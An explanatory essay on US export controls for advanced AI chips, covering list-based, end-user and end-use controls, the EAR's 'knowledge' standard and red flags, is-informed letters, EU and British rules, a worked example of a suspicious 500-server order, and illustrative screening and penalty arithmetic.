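# Objective and end-use export controls: what a seller can know, and what a government can enforce

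## How export controls decide which sales need a licence

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. They cover weapons, the materials and machines for making them, and civilian products with military uses, called dual-use goods. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to limit China's access to chips for training and running AI models.

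Few export controls ban a sale outright. Most require the seller to apply for a licence. Because most trade needs no licence, each control needs a trigger, a fact about a sale that means it requires one. The trigger may be a fact about the product, such as its computing speed, or about what the buyer will do with it. A seller can measure a chip's speed before shipping it, but it is much harder to find out what a customer's customer will do with the chip a year later, and sometimes nobody knows yet.

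In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of dual-use goods through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under BIS's *General Prohibitions*, a company may export without a licence unless the regulations require one. To find out whether they do, an exporter works through five questions in BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. The last question concerns conduct such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons project. The other four correspond to four kinds of control, which work differently.

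### One server, four tests

Suppose that in December 2026 an American manufacturer has an order for a server full of advanced AI chips. The buyer is a reseller in Malaysia, which plans to sell the server on to a data centre there.

The manufacturer starts by classifying the machine. BIS publishes the Commerce Control List, which describes products in technical terms and gives each entry a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips come under ECCN 3A090 and computers containing them under 4A090. To find the right entry, the manufacturer compares the chips' performance with the figures in the description. It has the data sheets, so it can do this without knowing anything about the reseller. If it is unsure, it can ask BIS, which must tell exporters how their products are classified. A product that falls under the EAR but matches no entry is labelled EAR99. A licence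 requirement for products on a published list is called a *list-based control*.

Whether a product on the list needs a licence also depends on the country it is going to. For most products the exporter consults the Country Chart, a table in the EAR where an X marks each combination of country and reason for control that requires a licence. For AI chips the regulations name the countries in their text. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November, added Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion, the movement of a product to a user, place or use other than the declared one. Because of that change, this sale to Malaysia needs a licence that the country alone would not have required a week earlier. If the server is for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, however,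 the exporter only has to report the sale.

If the reseller were in Japan instead, the destination would not make a licence necessary, but the manufacturer would still have to check the buyer. It would have to look up the buyer's name on the Entity List, BIS's published list of companies, institutions and people whose activities the US government considers contrary to its national security or foreign policy interests. The list includes Huawei. A sale involving a listed party needs a licence to the extent the list specifies, and the requirement can cover any item under the EAR, including EAR99 goods. The manufacturer would also have to find out who owns the reseller and the data centre, because AI chips need a licence if they are for a company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including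 China. Both requirements are *end-user controls*, which depend on who will receive or use the product.

The last factor is how the server will be used. Under the November rule, which is an *end-use control*, the manufacturer needs a licence if it has "knowledge" (in law, awareness of a high probability as well as certainty) that the server will go into a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies from those same embargoed countries or Macau. BIS measures the volume across the whole data centre and other data centres linked to it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A company selling a single server therefore has to learn about all of the operator's large tenants, though it has no contract with any of them and can't identify them from the server's data sheets or destination.

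### Who has to judge the use

The buyer's plans matter under list-based controls as well as end-use controls. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, notes in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* that BIS considers the end user and the end use when it decides whether to grant a licence for a listed product. Under a list-based control, the seller only has to recognise its own product and check the country to know whether to apply. Officials, who may have intelligence reports, then examine the buyer's plans. Under an end-use control, the seller has to judge those plans first, because that judgement determines whether it must apply at all. If the seller sees nothing wrong, the government may never hear of the sale.

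The basic prohibition on exporting listed products depends, in BIS's words, on "the correct classification of your item and the ultimate destination". The prohibition on serving barred users and uses applies to a person who "knowingly" exports to them. The basic prohibition does not contain that word, and an exporter who misclassifies an item still needs the licence.

End-use controls are vague but broad. Many are *catch-all controls*, which cover products that are on no list. The classic ones concern weapons of mass destruction. Under BIS's *Control Policy* (2012), an exporter needed a licence for any item under the EAR if it knew that someone would use the item in chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world. The missile rule in the same text also required a licence when an exporter knew that its goods were for rockets in certain countries but could not determine the rockets' range.

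Definitions in the literature tend to treat end-use controls and catch-all controls as the same thing. Wolf (2024), who ran this part of the Commerce Department under President Obama, describes end-use controls in *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission* as controls on unlisted items for specific uses. The November 2026 rule doesn't fit that description because it applies a test of use to chips already on the control list, so a sale that passes on product and country can still fail because of the tenants.

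A *licence* is BIS's permission for particular exports, granted on application. A *licence exception* is a published permission that any seller may use without applying, as long as the sale meets all its conditions. Exceptions mostly lift requirements based on the product and the country. With a few stated exemptions, they do not lift requirements based on the user or the use, so a seller that qualifies for an exception still has to ask who the buyer is and what the product is for.

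Other governments have fewer of these tools. According to CSIS, all US allies run list-based controls, mostly using lists they agree in multilateral groups, and most can add products of their own. But the European Union has no equivalent of the Entity List, so it has to use sanctions law to restrict a named company. Allied end-use controls mostly cover only weapons of mass destruction and military uses.

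### After the first sale

The order from Malaysia involves at least two sales, and the manufacturer is a party to only one of them. American law can still apply to the second because it covers the product even after it has been exported. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers "all U.S. origin items wherever located", along with some foreign-made goods that contain enough controlled American content or that derive from specified American technology. That last category matters a great deal for AI chips, since factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced ones. Each new transaction in a product covered by the regulations raises the same questions as the original export, though it does not always require a licence.

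If the reseller ships the server from Malaysia to China, the shipment is a *reexport*, which BIS's *What is a reexport?* defines as a shipment from one foreign country to another. If it sells the server to a different data centre in Kuala Lumpur, the sale is an *in-country transfer*, which BIS's *Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines as a change in a product's user or use within the same foreign country.

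The definition includes a change of use without a change of owner, which may be the hardest case for AI servers. Suppose the data centre buys the server in good faith for Malaysian customers and a year later rents most of its capacity to a Chinese company. Under the November rule, the data centre's owner or operator now needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. An inspector counting the servers would not detect the change, because none of them has moved.

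In each of these cases the duty to apply falls on a foreign company, which may not know American law or may prefer to ignore it. BIS can impose civil penalties on the company and cut it off from further American exports. The manufacturer also has obligations, because the EAR forbid anyone to service or finance an item knowing that a violation has occurred. It may therefore be barred from repairing a server that has turned up in the wrong country. But the manufacturer has usually been paid by then, and it does not see where the product goes after reaching the reseller. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* refers to press investigations that found smuggled orders worth more than $100 million, with entire servers among the goods.

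### What makes a control objective

A control is *objective* when the seller and a government inspector can apply its test to the same facts and get the same answer before the product ships. The performance thresholds for AI chips clearly qualify, because two engineers with the same data sheet should agree on whether a chip meets them. If they disagree, BIS can settle it.

The word "objective" describes only how the test works. Classifying a complicated product can still take an expert days, and a clear threshold can still be set in the wrong place.

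An end-use test can fail in two ways. Two honest people may read the same order file and disagree about whether it shows a high probability of forbidden use. More diligence helps with this problem. It does not help when the decisive fact does not exist on the day of shipment, because the tenant who will make the use unlawful has not yet signed a contract.

It is tempting to equate objective controls with list-based ones. They overlap heavily, but they come apart in both directions. A rule based on destination can be objective without listing any products; a full embargo on a country is the plainest example. (Even here the law refers to the country of *ultimate* destination, which a seller dealing with a reseller takes partly on trust.)

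The headquarters test for AI chips is as objective in form as a performance figure, but it can be harder for a seller to apply. It depends on whether a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, which is settled before shipment and which anyone with the complete ownership records could establish. The seller may not have those records, though, and a buyer can hide a Chinese parent behind holding companies and nominee shareholders. In the November rule, BIS tells data centres, chip factories and exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on direct and indirect ownership, in effect admitting that the company register won't always be enough.

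The Entity List has the same weakness. Checking a name against the list is mechanical, but it misses companies that belong to a listed group under another name. According to CSIS, several Chinese chip firms linked to Huawei, including SwaySure and Qingdao Si'En, operated with few or no restrictions until BIS listed them in December 2024. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule to extend listings to the affiliates of listed companies, which would have required sellers to research a buyer's shareholders as well as check its name. The government suspended the rule for a year from 10 November (Federal Register, 2025).

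Some list entries refer to an item's purpose. The treatment of chips under ECCN 3A090 depends partly on whether they are "designed or marketed for data centers", a phrase that Morrison Foerster discusses in connection with the duties of chip factories. An older text of the EAR, in Chan Robles' *Commerce and Foreign Trade*, refers to an entry for items "for surreptitious interception of wire or oral communications". Such wording is less precise than a numerical threshold, but it differs from an end-use control because it concerns the maker's purpose. That purpose is recorded in design documents and sales brochures, which exist before the sale and which both the seller and an inspector can read. An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do later, such as how a data centre in Malaysia will use its spare capacity next year, which those documents don't record.

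### The mixture in US chip rules

American rules on AI chips have combined all four kinds of control. The package of 7 October 2022 put high-performance chips on the control list, required licences for China in particular, and added an end-use control on products for making advanced chips there. This end-use control reached ordinary commercial chipmaking. CSIS calls it the first American end-use control to go beyond weapons of mass destruction, but BIS's text of 2012 already had sections on military end uses in China and on general-purpose microprocessors for military users. In October 2023 BIS widened the range of chips and countries and began to consider where a buyer has its headquarters as well as its address. In December 2024 it added 140 companies to the Entity List. The AI Diffusion Rule, a plan of January 2025 for worldwide licensing, was never enforced. A year later BIS's *Revision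 to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials judge applications to sell certain chips to China. Its conditions include a requirement that the buyer screen its remote users. The rule of November 2026 formally repealed the worldwide plan and replaced it with the five new destinations and the test of whom a data centre serves.

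## What the law expects a seller to know

The November 2026 rule on data centres, like most American end-use controls, applies only to a seller with "knowledge" of the forbidden use. BIS defines that word broadly in section 772.1 of the EAR. Knowledge of a circumstance includes both "positive knowledge that the circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur" and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". The same definition applies wherever the regulations use "reason to know" or "reason to believe".

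Officials can rarely prove what a seller was thinking, so the definition allows them to infer awareness from evidence of "conscious disregard of facts known to a person" or "willful avoidance of facts". A sales manager who reads an email about sending the servers on to Shenzhen and ships them anyway has consciously disregarded a known fact. A manager who tells the staff to stop forwarding such emails has willfully avoided the facts. But a manager who never came across the plan, and did nothing to avoid learning of it, does not have knowledge in this sense, even if a more careful colleague would have found out.

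In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard to the definition of "knowledge", which would have covered what a sensible exporter ought to have realised. It also proposed replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not". Neither phrase is in the definition today. The definition doesn't give a percentage either, so a seller that puts the chance of diversion at 40 per cent has to guess whether that counts as high.

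The "high probability" wording dates from 1996, in a decade when exporters and officials were disputing how such tests should work, but BIS has begun to rely on it more heavily. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant Sized Penalties* (2025), a post on the university's compliance blog, describes a settlement based on the exporter's awareness of a high probability and not just on actual knowledge. The post calls this an escalation. It also notes that American law on foreign bribery has used the same standard since 1988 to reach companies that pay bribes through agents. The parallel is close because in both cases an intermediary does the illegal part out of the company's sight.

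Because the definition of knowledge covers a "future occurrence", a manufacturer of AI chips can be aware of a high probability that a data centre will serve a Chinese company before the two have signed anything, for instance because the operator has told its investors that it is building for that client. Without such a sign, the manufacturer does not have that awareness. Morrison Foerster reads the November rule as depending on what the seller knew at the time of the transaction, so what the seller learns a year later does not make the original sale unlawful.

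### Red flags and the duty to ask

The "Know Your Customer" guidance in BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* explains how to act under this definition. The seller starts by looking for *red flags*, circumstances that suggest the goods may be going to the wrong user, use or country. If the seller sees none in the information that comes to it, it has no general duty to "go behind" the customer's statements. It may rely on them and repeat them in its own export documents.

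Once a red flag appears, the seller must ask about the end use, the end user or the country of ultimate destination, verify the answers, and then reassess all the information it has. The sale can go ahead if the answers explain the flag, but a seller that ships without such an explanation risks a later finding that it had knowledge at the time. A seller that still has doubts should drop the sale or give BIS the facts, usually in a licence application, and wait for a response.

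A company does not protect itself by arranging never to see a red flag. BIS calls this self-blinding and usually treats it as a reason for a heavier penalty. Its example is a firm that tells its sales force to discourage customers from discussing what the product is for. The guidance forbids cutting off information that would arrive "in the normal course of business", so a manufacturer that has always sold through distributors, and has therefore never heard much about its final customers, does not seem to be self-blinding if it carries on as before. A manufacturer would be self-blinding if it switched to distributors in order to stop hearing about its customers.

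The definition of knowledge also leaves unclear whether a company knows whatever any one of its employees knows, a problem Export Law Blog raised when BIS charged a firm called Amplifier Research with "acting with knowledge" of illegal exports. According to the guidance, an employee's knowledge can count as the firm's, so BIS wants staff to pass red flags up to senior people who can judge them. BIS may regard a company without such a procedure as self-blinding.

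BIS states that the guidance "does not change or interpret the EAR", so a seller that follows every step has good evidence of honesty but no guaranteed immunity. Sellers also cannot simply rely on the customer where the EAR expressly require an inquiry. The ownership research that BIS demands in the November 2026 rule appears to be such a requirement, because the rule's summary does not make it depend on a red flag. Sellers of AI chips therefore have much less freedom than before to trust a customer who gives no cause for suspicion.

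### The red flags for chips

BIS lists 29 red flags but does not claim that the list is complete. The older ones would apply in almost any industry. Examples include a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers, a buyer offering cash for a very expensive machine, and a final delivery address that is a freight forwarder's.

In October 2023, BIS began adding red flags specific to the chip industry. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added eight in December 2024. Companies had been asking the government to name the Chinese factories that make advanced chips, so they would not have to identify them. BIS added some of these factories to the Entity List on the same day as the eight new flags, but told exporters to keep looking for red flags in their other sales.

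Some of the eight red flags concern customers that may be acting for a company on the Entity List. If a new customer shares senior managers or leading engineers with a listed company, or asks for a product that the seller first designed for a customer now on the list, the seller has to inquire. Under another flag, if a bridge or tunnel connects a factory that makes older chips to one that makes advanced chips, BIS treats the two as a single facility unless it has issued an advisory opinion that the first factory doesn't make advanced chips.

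For AI servers, the most useful of the eight flags is probably the one for an uncertain owner or user. BIS gives the example of a distributor that orders chipmaking equipment but has no factory. The distributor can't be the real user, so the seller has to find out who is. BIS applies the flag especially to advanced chips and supercomputers, because their sellers would typically know the users. Another flag covers requests to repair or upgrade a machine that needed a licence when it was sold. If nobody can show that there was one, the supplier has to resolve the question before it sends an engineer.

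Several of the chip red flags are circular. Red flags are supposed to help a seller decide whether it has "knowledge", but one of these applies when the exporter already has "knowledge" that the customer intends to make supercomputers or chips that the end-use rules would restrict.

The last two flags on the list now have little or no effect. Flag 28, which came from the AI Diffusion Rule (BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*), called on cloud companies to inquire when they helped certain foreign customers train AI models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) fell under ECCN 4E091. The November 2026 rule abolished that classification, so the flag no longer applies to anything. Flag 29 belongs to the suspended rule on affiliates of listed companies. It would require a seller that knows of a listed owner to work out the size of the owner's stake or, if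 it cannot, to get whatever licence a sale to the owner would need. Ignorance, which usually helps the seller, would then work against it. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the flag on hold until 10 January 2027.

### Is-informed letters

Several end-use sections in Part 744 of the EAR also let BIS remove the guesswork by notifying a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports because they carry an "unacceptable risk" of a forbidden use or of diversion. Exporters call this an *is-informed letter*. The notice must come from a senior official or at that official's direction, and BIS must follow an oral notice with a written one within two working days. BIS can give the same notice to everyone by amending the regulations.

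Once the letter arrives, the company needs a licence for the exports it covers, even if the product is on no list and the company's own inquiries about its customers found nothing wrong. A letter that names products and countries is close to an objective control, because staff can check each order against the text. BIS wrote to Nvidia about its H20 chip in 2025 and to the AI company Anthropic about its models in 2026.

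The letter binds only the company that receives it. A competitor can go on selling a similar product and may never learn of the letter, because BIS does not normally publish such letters. But the competitor cannot take the absence of a letter as approval, because the end-use sections require any seller with knowledge of a forbidden use to get a licence, whether or not BIS has written to it.

In July 2024 guidance, BIS described a milder version, the "red flag" letter, which warns a company about a particular customer without imposing a licence requirement. A company that gets one has a duty to inquire, and would find it very hard to argue later that it was unaware of the risk.

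### When ignorance is a defence

American export law punishes some violations, including unlicensed exports of listed products, without proof of knowledge. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a federal appeals court held that the government could impose civil penalties under the export control statute of the time without showing that the exporter knew of the violation. Under the present statute, civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction. Criminal punishment requires a wilful violation and can include up to 20 years in prison.

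Other violations, mainly those of the end-use controls, do depend on knowledge. So does a violation of General Prohibition Ten, which BIS's *Part 732* summarises as proceeding with a transaction despite knowing of a past or imminent violation. This prohibition applies to unlisted goods as well as listed ones.

A deceived seller's liability therefore depends on what the customer lied about. If a data centre operator hides a large Chinese tenant and nothing in the order raises a red flag, the manufacturer has no knowledge of the forbidden use, so the end-use control does not apply to its sale. But if a reseller in Japan claims that the servers are for Osaka when it has planned from the start to ship them to China, then China is the country of ultimate destination. The requirement for a licence to export AI chips there does not depend on what the manufacturer knew, so on a strict reading the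 manufacturer has made an unlicensed export. BIS considers wilfulness and the quality of a company's compliance programme when it sets penalties, and may at its discretion treat a deceived seller with good records leniently.

A buyer commits its own violation if it gives the seller a false end-use statement to pass on to the government. BIS prohibits false statements in connection with export control documents, including those made "indirectly through any other person".

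### Along the resale chain

Most AI chips pass through several companies before anyone uses them. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), some Nvidia customers buy directly from the company, some from server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, and others through distributors and resellers. The few major distributors, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely deal with end customers and instead supply many small, scattered resellers.

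Each company in the chain is responsible for its own transaction and its own knowledge. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller resells the chips, unless they know that the reseller intends to divert the chips. This holds in practice, but a diversion planned before the first export raises the problem of ultimate destination just described.

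The companies nearest the final customer have the best chance of seeing a red flag, and many of them are foreign. BIS can fine a foreign reseller on its own authority, but the Justice Department can't imprison anyone without obtaining an indictment and, if the person is abroad, an extradition. So the law places the heaviest duty to inquire on companies that American officials find hard to reach. Officials can easily reach the manufacturer in California, but it may not know of any red flags.

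### The European and British tests

The European test leaves the exporter less to decide. Article 4 of the EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, covers unlisted goods intended for weapons of mass destruction and missiles, for military use in countries under an arms embargo, or for use as parts of illegally exported military goods. An exporter needs an authorisation if the national authority informs it that its goods may be for one of these uses. If the exporter is itself "aware" of such a use, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require an authorisation. Article 4 does not define "aware". In 2024 guidelines on a similar control for surveillance technology, the European Commission interpreted the word as positive knowledge and considered a mere possibility insufficient, though it also expected exporters to take steps to inform themselves. This standard is narrower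 than "high probability", but member states may extend their controls to exporters who have "grounds for suspecting" one of these uses.

Great Britain kept an older version of the EU regulation after Brexit and supplements it with the Export Control Order 2008. Its rules keep the "informed" and "aware" triggers and add a third, suspicion, for weapons of mass destruction. An exporter with grounds for suspecting such a use needs a licence, unless it has made all reasonable enquiries about the proposed use and is satisfied that the goods will not be used that way. British exporters of ordinary goods can therefore come under the control on weapons of mass destruction on weaker evidence than American ones. The order itself contains this exception, whereas the equivalent step for American exporters, reassessing the sale after an inquiry, appears only in guidance. Suspicion alone does not trigger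 the British control on military uses in embargoed countries, a group that has included China since 2022.

### An order for 500 servers

In December 2026 a reseller in Japan asks an American manufacturer for 500 AI servers with eight chips each, 4,000 chips in all. The customer is a Japanese data centre company founded in March. It will pay the whole price in advance and does not want the manufacturer to install anything. The reseller gives a freight forwarder's warehouse in Yokohama as the final delivery address.

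Exporting these chips to Japan does not in itself require a licence, so whether the seller needs one depends on the customer and the use. Buying through a reseller is normal in this trade and is not a red flag if the reseller names the real user. Several other facts in the order do give the seller a duty to ask.

| Fact in the order | Why the seller must ask | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
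| The customer is nine months old | It has little business background | Company records, directors with a history in the industry, and the full line of owners up to the ultimate parent |
| It wants 500 servers but has no visible clients | The order does not fit the buyer's apparent needs | Signed contracts with tenants whose headquarters the seller can check |
| The goods go to a freight forwarder | A forwarder is not the user of a server | A lease on a named data centre with enough power, and delivery to that address |
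| The customer pays everything in advance | Buyers normally finance purchases of this size | Evidence from a bank or investor of where the money comes from |
| The customer declines installation | Buyers normally want this service | A contract with another qualified installer at the same site |

The customer's power supply is a good check because it is hard to misrepresent in documents for long. An eight-chip server can draw 10 kilowatts or more, so 500 of them need at least 5 megawatts before cooling. Two floors of an office building can't supply that much, so if that is all the customer has leased, the servers are going somewhere else.

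The manufacturer could have relied on a signed promise that the servers will stay in Japan and serve no Chinese company if there were no red flags. Because there are, it has to verify the promise with something other than another statement from the same customer. If the customer refuses to name the tenants on grounds of confidentiality, the question remains open, even if confidentiality clauses are common in the industry. The manufacturer then has to abandon the sale or take the facts to BIS.

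Some answers end the inquiry because they show that a licence is needed. If the ownership records show a parent company in Hangzhou, the manufacturer needs a licence under the headquarters test, which BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates to November 2023. If the largest tenant is a Chinese AI company, the November rule is likely to require a licence because of the use.

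A sale is harder to judge when the buyer answers honestly, as many new data centres could, that it has no tenants yet and will look for them once the building opens. The manufacturer can't know who the tenants will be, but it still has to explain why a company with no clients wants 500 servers. A credible business plan, funding that does not come from a likely Chinese client and a contract that bars such tenants would probably be enough, although the EAR sets no threshold.

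If the manufacturer accepts those answers and ships, its sale remains lawful even if the data centre takes on a large Chinese tenant in 2027, because the manufacturer had no knowledge of that in December 2026.

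## Why sellers, buyers and governments know different things

A seller may lack the decisive fact about a sale for four separate reasons. The fact may not exist, as with the Japanese data centre, which could not name its tenants because it had none. More often the fact exists, but the buyer may be hiding it, a reseller further along may be withholding it, or it may be in an intelligence file. A rule can address one of these causes without affecting the others.

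### Four information failures

A buyer may hide what it is before the sale, and those with the most to hide have the most reason to do so. A published list of barred companies gives them an incentive to disguise themselves. According to Export Compliance Daily's *US Needs ‘Precision’ Controls, Not ‘Meat Cleaver’ Entity List Approach*, Christopher Padilla said in a congressional debate in July 2023 that the Entity List was ineffective against China because listed companies can change their names, move or form partnerships. Padilla had run export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush and by then managed IBM's lobbying.

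A buyer may also change how it uses the product after the sale, as when the Malaysian data centre rents its capacity to a Chinese company a year later. Only someone who monitors the product after it is sold can detect the change.

Information gets lost in resale even when everyone is honest. A distributor knows its reseller, and the reseller knows the data centre, but neither has much reason to pass its customer's name back up the chain. If a reseller names its customers, the manufacturer may start selling to them directly. Wolf urged the United States and its allies to pool their data mining and investigations, especially on distributors and resellers, and warned that new rules without such work are "wildly less effective".

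The government may know that a buyer is a front and not tell the seller. Wolf gives this as a reason for having licences, since they let officials assess an export beforehand with "information that would not be available to the exporter". Sharing that information with a sales department could expose an informant or an intercepted message, and might tip off the buyer. The government releases some of its conclusions through the Entity List and is-informed letters, usually without the evidence. Manufacturers also know things that officials don't, such as what a normal order looks like and which customers never ask for repairs.

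Now suppose a government uses an objective control, requiring a licence for every advanced chip going to a certain country, whatever the purpose. A change of use no longer affects whether the sale needs a licence, although it can still matter if officials attach conditions to the licence. The government's secrecy also does much less harm, because the officials who have the intelligence see each order when the seller applies. Concealment is harder but still possible. The buyer gains nothing by lying to the seller about its business, but it can still lie about the destination country or lie to the officials. Resale remains a problem, since chips sold lawfully to a country outside the rule can be resold to the restricted country.

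In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) finds the same weakness in the American chip controls. They rely on somebody to verify how the chips are used after the sale and to detect diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either.

### Why computing is an extreme case

Orders for specialised goods reveal something about the buyer. Wolf gives the example of a radiation-hardened chip that a missile needs to work. Governments built the post-Cold War control system for such goods, when, he says, civil and military applications were easier to tell apart. But an order for AI chips shows only that the buyer wants a lot of computing power. An advertising company, a weather service and a weapons laboratory could buy the same server and run it at the same load.

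A factory that switches from civilian to military parts usually needs new tools and materials, and buying them leaves traces. But a computer's owner only has to run a different program, so the same computer can forecast rainfall in the morning and simulate warheads in the evening.

Measurements from outside a computer reveal little about its purpose. Electricity records can show that a building contains a large computing cluster, but Ansari notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling. Software that also analyses network traffic and processor activity has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but only in cooperative settings. Nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work. Even a perfect detector would establish only that a customer was training a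 model, not whether the model was meant to choose advertisements or military targets.

A use test for computing therefore tends to become a test of who the user is. The November 2026 rule, for example, depends on where a data centre's customers are headquartered, not on what they compute.

Some former officials think that knowing the end user's identity is not enough either. In the 2023 debate, Nazak Nikakhtar, a former acting under secretary at BIS, took a harder line than Padilla. She said there were no effective end-user checks in China and wanted to stop all sensitive technology exports there. But they agreed about military-civil fusion, China's policy of putting civilian technology to military use. Padilla said this policy meant that restrictions on particular end users were no longer appropriate, and he favoured narrow controls that apply to the whole country.

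### A screening example with invented numbers

In this invented example, 1,000 companies order AI servers and 20 of them intend to divert the goods. The seller's check flags 80 per cent of the diverters and 10 per cent of the honest buyers. The diverters then learn what the check looks for and prepare a cover story with a website, a lease and a plausible business plan. After that, the check flags only 30 per cent of them.

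| | No cover story | Cover story |
|---|---|---|
| Diverters flagged, out of 20 | 16 | 6 |
| Honest buyers flagged, out of 980 | 98 | 98 |
| Share of flagged buyers who are diverters | 14% | 6% |
| Diverters missed | 4 | 14 |
| Honest sales lost for each diversion stopped, if the seller refuses every flagged buyer | about 6 | about 16 |
| Share of unflagged buyers who are diverters | 0.5% | 1.6% |

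Most flagged buyers are honest even when the check works well, because there are 49 honest buyers for every diverter. A 14 per cent chance of diversion would be hard to call a "high probability", so it makes sense that a red flag requires the seller to inquire but does not by itself forbid the sale. In the last row, where diverters have cover stories, passing the check lowers the chance that a buyer is a diverter only from 2 to 1.6 per cent, so a clean file adds little evidence that the buyer is honest.

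Questioning flagged buyers can improve the odds. If 12 of the 16 flagged diverters and 10 of the 98 honest buyers fail to explain themselves, more than half of the buyers still under suspicion are diverters. But a company that has prepared a cover story has probably prepared answers too. In the case where only 6 diverters are flagged, if 3 of them and the same 10 honest buyers fail to explain themselves, diverters make up 23 per cent of the buyers still under suspicion, and 17 of the original 20 diverters get their servers.

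A diverter can also try again elsewhere. Ansari, discussing identity checks by cloud companies, points out that a customer refused by one provider can split its demand among several providers or countries. If each seller has a 30 per cent chance of flagging a diverter, and refuses whenever it does, a diverter that approaches three sellers has a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one that will serve it. This assumes the checks are independent. Sellers who look for the same things will tend to catch or miss the same buyers, so the true figure would be lower.

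The result also depends heavily on how common diverters are. If 20 per cent of buyers in a market were diverters, two-thirds of the buyers flagged by the original check would be diverters. BIS is better placed than a single seller to estimate how common they are, because it can combine intelligence with records from many exporters. It can act on its estimate by requiring licences for particular countries, such as the five it added in November 2026, without revealing the evidence behind the estimate.

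### How Chinese law affects due diligence

An honest buyer in China may not be free to answer the questions that, in the example, would usually clear it. Wolf asked Congress to require a public report on how Chinese laws affect export controls, including the National Intelligence Law, the Data Security Law, the Counter-Espionage Law and the rules against foreign sanctions. He wanted the report to examine whether American officials can still assess the risk of diversion when they review licence applications, whether audits and disclosures are reliable, and whether companies can comply at all. He also wanted to know whether the State Department's travel warnings make compliance harder, presumably because staff who will not travel cannot visit a customer.

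Wolf's recommendation is evidence that an experienced practitioner saw an obstacle, but he offered no cases or measurements to show how large it is. The text of the laws makes his concern reasonable. Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids companies in China to give data stored there to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval, so a buyer might hesitate to hand over usage records that the seller would pass to BIS. Hired investigators also run risks. In March 2023 the Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American due diligence firm, and detained five of its employees.

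When honest buyers have a legal reason to stay silent, silence is weaker evidence of guilt. Suppose the check in the example also flags buyers that refuse to answer, and half of the honest buyers now refuse. The seller would flag 490 honest buyers along with the 16 diverters, so only 3 per cent of the flagged companies would be diverters. The problem can also affect sales outside China, because a data centre in Malaysia may belong to a holding company that keeps its records in Shanghai.

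### What an inquiry is worth to the seller

A seller also has to want the answer. Take an order worth $150 million on which the seller would earn $15 million. The maximum civil fine, twice the value of the transaction, would be $300 million. If the seller is sure that the buyer will divert the goods, the expected fine exceeds the profit when

*chance of detection × fine > profit*

which here means a chance above 5 per cent. For a company that keeps half the price as profit, the chance would have to be above 25 per cent. "Detection" has to include proof: under an end-use control, BIS must show that the seller had knowledge as well as that the servers went astray.

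A seller that only suspects the buyer has less to fear, because there may be no diversion to detect. If the chance of diversion is 14 per cent, as it is for a flagged buyer in the example, the expected fine exceeds a $15 million profit only if the chance of detection is above 36 per cent. For the company with the larger margin, the expected fine would not exceed the profit even if detection were certain.

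These calculations leave out prison, the loss of export privileges and damage to the company's reputation, any of which could matter more than the fine. They also treat a refused sale as lost profit, but when chips are scarce, the seller can offer the same servers to another customer, so refusing a doubtful buyer costs it little. On the other hand, BIS seldom has to impose the maximum fine, and a small reseller may go bankrupt before paying it.

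A seller has the least incentive to investigate a buyer when the order raises no red flag. Suppose an inquiry costs $100,000 and always reveals whether a buyer will divert the goods, and 2 per cent of buyers will. Asking has an expected cost of $400,000, which combines the $100,000 for the inquiry with a 2 per cent chance of losing $15 million in profit. Under an end-use control the seller gets no legal benefit in return, because a seller without knowledge of diversion commits no violation, and asking can only give it that knowledge. If the seller were liable regardless of knowledge, as it can be when listed goods go to a country that needs a licence, asking would be worthwhile once the chance of detection rose above about 7 per cent. The law's ban on self-blinding and its duty to follow up red flags reduce this problem, but a seller with an ordinary-looking order still has little to gain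 by asking.

Online publishing once had a similar problem. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) recounts two American defamation cases from the 1990s. CompuServe escaped liability for a newsletter on its service because the court believed the company could not screen what users uploaded and had no reason to know of the defamation. Because Prodigy did screen messages, the court gave it a publisher's heavier responsibility for one it had let through. The court acknowledged that Prodigy might prefer to become more passive. Congress overrode the Prodigy decision by statute in 1996.

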